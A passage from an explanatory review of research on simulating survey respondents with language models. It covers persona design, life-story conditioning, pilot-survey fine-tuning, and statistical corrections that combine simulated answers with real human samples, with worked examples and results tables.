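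People's lack of knowledge was also hard to reproduce. The savings question was how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. Nearly all the demographics-only personas gave the correct answer, €2,420. Personas with survey answers made more mistakes, but still far fewer than people did, and they failed to reproduce people's "don't know" answers. A bank that tested a savings leaflet on either set would greatly underestimate how many people need the arithmetic explained.

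The researchers also tried to reproduce a study of 270 working Americans, which found that financial knowledge, willingness to take risks and thinking about the future interact in their effect on retirement saving. Only personas with survey answers, this time about 465 per person from the General Social Survey, produced a significant three-way interaction, and it was weaker than the original (−0.09 compared with −0.19). For these personas, the interaction between risk-taking and future thinking also had the wrong sign (−0.09 instead of 0.13), and knowledge predicted saving too strongly (0.83 instead of 0.51).

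### Setting illness and hardship in advance

A researcher without such records can use health statistics to decide how many personas should have a given health problem. For example, 14.5% of American adults had trouble falling asleep on most days in a 2020 survey, so a sample of 1,000 personas should include about 145 of them. Sleep problems are more common among people who are poor or live outside cities, so the program should assign them more often to personas with those traits. Assigning them at random would repeat the error in the Korean dataset, which had the right totals but combined traits incorrectly.

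Yun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, used this approach to create simulated users for testing AI health coaches. For diabetes, they started with the records of 345 people with type 2 diabetes and a list of 21 barriers to healthy living drawn from 100 research articles. A program chose a category of barrier according to how common it was in the health data, picked a barrier from that category, and found a person whose symptoms fitted it. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote a backstory around that barrier.

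Experts read 25 conversations between simulated users and a coach, and judged that all 25 users showed the intended barrier. In 75 separate pairs of conversations, they judged that the full persona showed the correct barrier better than a demographics-only persona 70% of the time. The design partly explains this result, because the demographics-only persona didn't specify which barrier to show.

The barriers that the demographics-only personas produced on their own are more informative. Too many concerned physical ability or the person's own plans and beliefs, and too few concerned social support or outside circumstances such as lack of time, money or access. Testing a coach on these users would often show how it encourages people, but rarely how it helps someone who cannot afford fresh food. But this evidence is indirect, because the coach, itself a language model, classified the barriers.

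Yun and colleagues simulated users with sleep complaints from 68 people's smartwatch data and personality scores. Human evaluators strongly preferred these users to ones based on demographics alone. But a model wrote each user's complaint, goals and barriers from those data, so the reasons for losing sleep were invented.

Assigning hardships to personas in advance requires no new survey if good statistics exist. It determines how many personas have a problem, but not how they talk about it or what they answer. The earlier study of life events showed that a persona who loses a job may become more conscientious in response. Yun and colleagues also leave open how to simulate people who ignore a coach's advice or falsely say they followed it.

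### Life stories and long interviews

Life stories written by base models need less human data because the researcher matches each story to a real respondent's demographics and does not need that person's opinions. Moon and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with about 10,000 stories. In *Anamnesis* (2026), Yu, Suh and colleagues built a public website with 35,000 longer stories and repeated the original tests on three Pew surveys.

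The table gives Wasserstein distances from the real answers. The 2024 columns are for Llama 3 70B and the 2026 columns for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Pew survey | Demographic prompt, 2024 | Life stories, 2024 | Demographic prompt, 2026 | Life stories, 2026 | Two halves of the real sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.235 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.346 | 0.218 | 0.091 |
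| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.081 |

The gains in 2024 were small. With a second model, Mixtral 8x22B, a short demographic biography beat the freely written stories on two of the three surveys. The abstract reports improvements of up to 18% and 27%, but these figures correspond to the difference between careful and random matching of stories to people, rather than between stories and demographic prompts.

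The 2026 stories reduced the distance more, by 23 to 37%. The model, the stories and the number of stories all changed between the two studies, so the comparison does not show which change helped. The distances were still about 1.7 to 2.6 times those between two halves of the real sample.

The longer stories come from the interview method of Kang and colleagues, in which a second model checks the base model's answers and rejects any that contradict earlier ones or contain stray text such as computer code. The second model has no instruction to remove answers for being bitter or miserable.

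Kang and colleagues tested the stories with questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other. A model can learn what outsiders believe about a group without learning what its members think, and questions about the opposing party help reveal the difference. Answers generated with the new stories matched human answers up to 87% more closely than those from earlier methods.

Matching stories by age, income, race and similar facts does not correct a shortage of illness or debt in them. It also left older people poorly represented in the 2024 study, where the distance on food and medicine was 0.303 for people aged 65 and over, compared with 0.200 for those under 50.

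With real interviews, the model doesn't have to invent a life story. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, which produced the 85% relative accuracy discussed earlier. The interviews took around 2,000 hours in total, far more human effort than most surveys require. An interview can include hardships that no questionnaire covers, but only if the person chooses to mention them.

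Later tests were less favourable. Kang and colleagues found that conditioning methods like Park's did not capture the differences between how partisans see themselves and how their opponents see them. The digital twins discussed earlier were no more accurate than generic personas despite the extensive information about each person, which is useful only if the model gives it the right weight.

### Training on a small pilot survey

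Survey teams often question a small pilot group first. Choi and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a pilot group's answers could simulate the other respondents. They trained Qwen3 8B on data from 74 of the 1,466 people in the South Korean COVID-19 survey, where each person rated 36 claims. They scored the model's answers for the remaining 1,392 people on the three kinds of fidelity introduced earlier.

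One trained version wrote its answer as text. The other had an added classifier, a small network that assigns a probability to each answer option.

| Method | Relations between variables (1 is perfect) | Distance between distributions (0 is perfect) | Correlation with individuals (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Training, answers written as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
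| Training, with the added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The same 74 people made the simulation better with one design and worse with the other. Even the better version clearly beat the untrained model on only one of the three measures, the distribution. The uncertainty ranges for the other two overlap. Its correlation of 0.37 with individuals means it explained about 14% of the variance between people in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. Each result comes from a single training run.

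The trained model did much worse for some groups. Its score for relations between variables was 0.85 overall, but 0.40 for conservatives and 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69. The estimate for conservatives is rough, ranging from 0 to 0.65. A pilot of 74 people with the same political mix as the full survey would contain only about 11 conservatives, too few to learn much about how they differ from one another.

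Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two people from the same demographic group give the same answer, and compared this with how often two random draws from a model match. Before training, draws from three of the four small Gemma and Qwen models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. Training on about 3,000 human answers brought all four models within 10% of the human rate on three major surveys.

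Three thousand answers could come from 100 people who each answer 30 questions. But small amounts of training data can make a model worse. Qwen3.5 2B's rate of agreement started close to the human rate, then rose to 2.2 times that rate before it recovered.

In Ziaei's experiment, described earlier, training on real survey answers instead narrowed the spread. Ziaei tested the model on questions left out of training, while Skobelev and colleagues checked their result on people left out. A model may learn how much people disagree about one question without learning how much they would disagree about another. As with the dispersion ratio, a perfect score would not guarantee that the simulated opinions match real ones.

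### Correcting the result with real answers

The last correction leaves the simulated respondents alone and adjusts the total. The researcher asks a random sample of real people the question, simulates the same people, and measures the average error. The simplest version is

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)

The first term is the average answer of N simulated respondents. The second is the average difference between the real answers y and the simulated answers ŷ of the n people in the sample.

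Suppose a city wants to know what share of its tenants missed a rent payment last year. In a simulation of 10,000 tenants, 12% did. The city then asks 100 real tenants and simulates the same 100. Of the real tenants, 20 say they missed a payment, compared with 11 in the simulation. The simulation is 9 percentage points too low in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 9 = 21%.

The correction removes the average error, but it can add noise. Its variance is

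Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − ŷ)/n

The second term is small only if the model predicts individual people accurately. If 8 of the 11 simulated tenants who missed a payment had missed one in reality, the standard error is 3.8 points, slightly lower than the 4.0 points from the 100 human answers alone. If only 5 of the 11 had, the standard error rises to 4.5 points, and the city would have got a more precise estimate by using only the human answers.

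A weight λ between 0 and 1 solves this problem by controlling how much the simulation counts:

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ λŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λŷⱼ)

At λ = 1 this is the simplest correction, and at λ = 0 it is the human average. When N is large, the best weight is roughly the covariance of the human and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones. If 5 of the 11 were right, that weight is 0.29:

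| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 12% | 0.3 points, ignoring its bias |
| 100 real tenants alone | 20% | 4.0 points |
| Simplest correction | 21% | 4.5 points |
| Weighted correction | 20.3% | 3.9 points |

The 10,000 simulated tenants have made the 100 real ones about as informative as 105.

Real results look similar. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) estimated Americans' average daily calorie intake, their views on their standard of living compared with their parents', and their opinion of the Supreme Court. They used four small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and 100 human answers per question. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value.

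| How the model simulated people | No correction | Simplest correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From demographics | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| From personas based on past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| After training on the same survey's earlier answers | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| After training on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |

The abstract reports uncorrected errors of 24 to 86%, but the 24% figure matches a baseline that uses no language model. The lowest average error among the language models is about 35%.

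Most of the large fall in error comes from the human answers. A random sample of 100 people has no systematic error, so the simulation can improve only its precision. The simplest correction reduced precision to that of a random sample of only 57 to 68 people. The weighted correction increased precision by less than 7% on average for every kind of simulation, and by 14% in the best single case. It gave the simulated answers average weights of only 0.05 to 0.3.

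Choi and colleagues' results suggest the same. They applied a weighted correction to four simulations, whose average ratings of false claims had ranged from 1.77 to 2.06. Afterwards, all four averages were 2.11 or 2.12. The true value was 2.04, so the correction made three of the four estimates worse. The 74 human answers evidently determined the result more than the choice of simulation did.

Training and correction need answers from different people. A model that has memorised its training answers reproduces them exactly, so its measured error on those people is zero and the correction changes nothing, even if the model is badly wrong about everyone else. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between the two uses and got the lowest error with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

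A correction to the total can also leave groups wrong. Suppose 30% of the city's tenants are poor, and the simulation is 30 points too low for them and accurate for everyone else. The total is then 9 points too low. Adding 9 points to every group fixes the total, but leaves the figure for poor tenants 21 points too low and makes the figure for everyone else 9 points too high. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet data, the correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting each group separately would avoid this but require data from enough real people in every group.

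Nor does the correction change any simulated person. A company that interviews its simulated customers will hear the same answers as before.

### Whether simulations may replace participants

In a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues argue that simulating people with language models is a promising research method. They name five problems they consider solvable, which *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* lists as diversity, bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), alienness (reaching humanlike answers in an unhuman way) and generalization. They see detailed personas and training on social science data as promising directions.

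Both approaches to correction have improved simulations since 2024, and the best results came from models and personas that used real people's answers. But these methods helped most where researchers already had plenty of human data, which weakens the case for using them where data is scarce.

Many researchers who build these tools oppose using them to replace human participants. Yu and colleagues state that their platform does not replace human studies and recommend it for testing questionnaires before recruiting people. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* warns against replacing real data collection with personas built from outside records, especially for hard-to-reach groups, because the results can look plausible but differ greatly from the group's real opinions.

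Other objections, such as Pew's objection on principle, would remain even if simulations became accurate, because they concern what participants are owed. Krsteski and colleagues add that participants would lose the income they earn from surveys, and that people should keep control over how companies use their answers.

Krsteski and colleagues suggest using statistically corrected simulated answers only when they make the estimate more precise than the human answers alone. Applying this rule requires a random sample of real people, so simulated answers can supplement a survey but not replace it.

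*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* recommends reporting how accurately personas were assigned to demographic groups and how many people each group contained. For a corrected estimate, readers also need the number of human answers and the weight given to the simulated ones. For example, a poll of 100 people and 10,000 simulated respondents is effectively a poll of the 100 people if the simulated answers have a weight of only 0.05.
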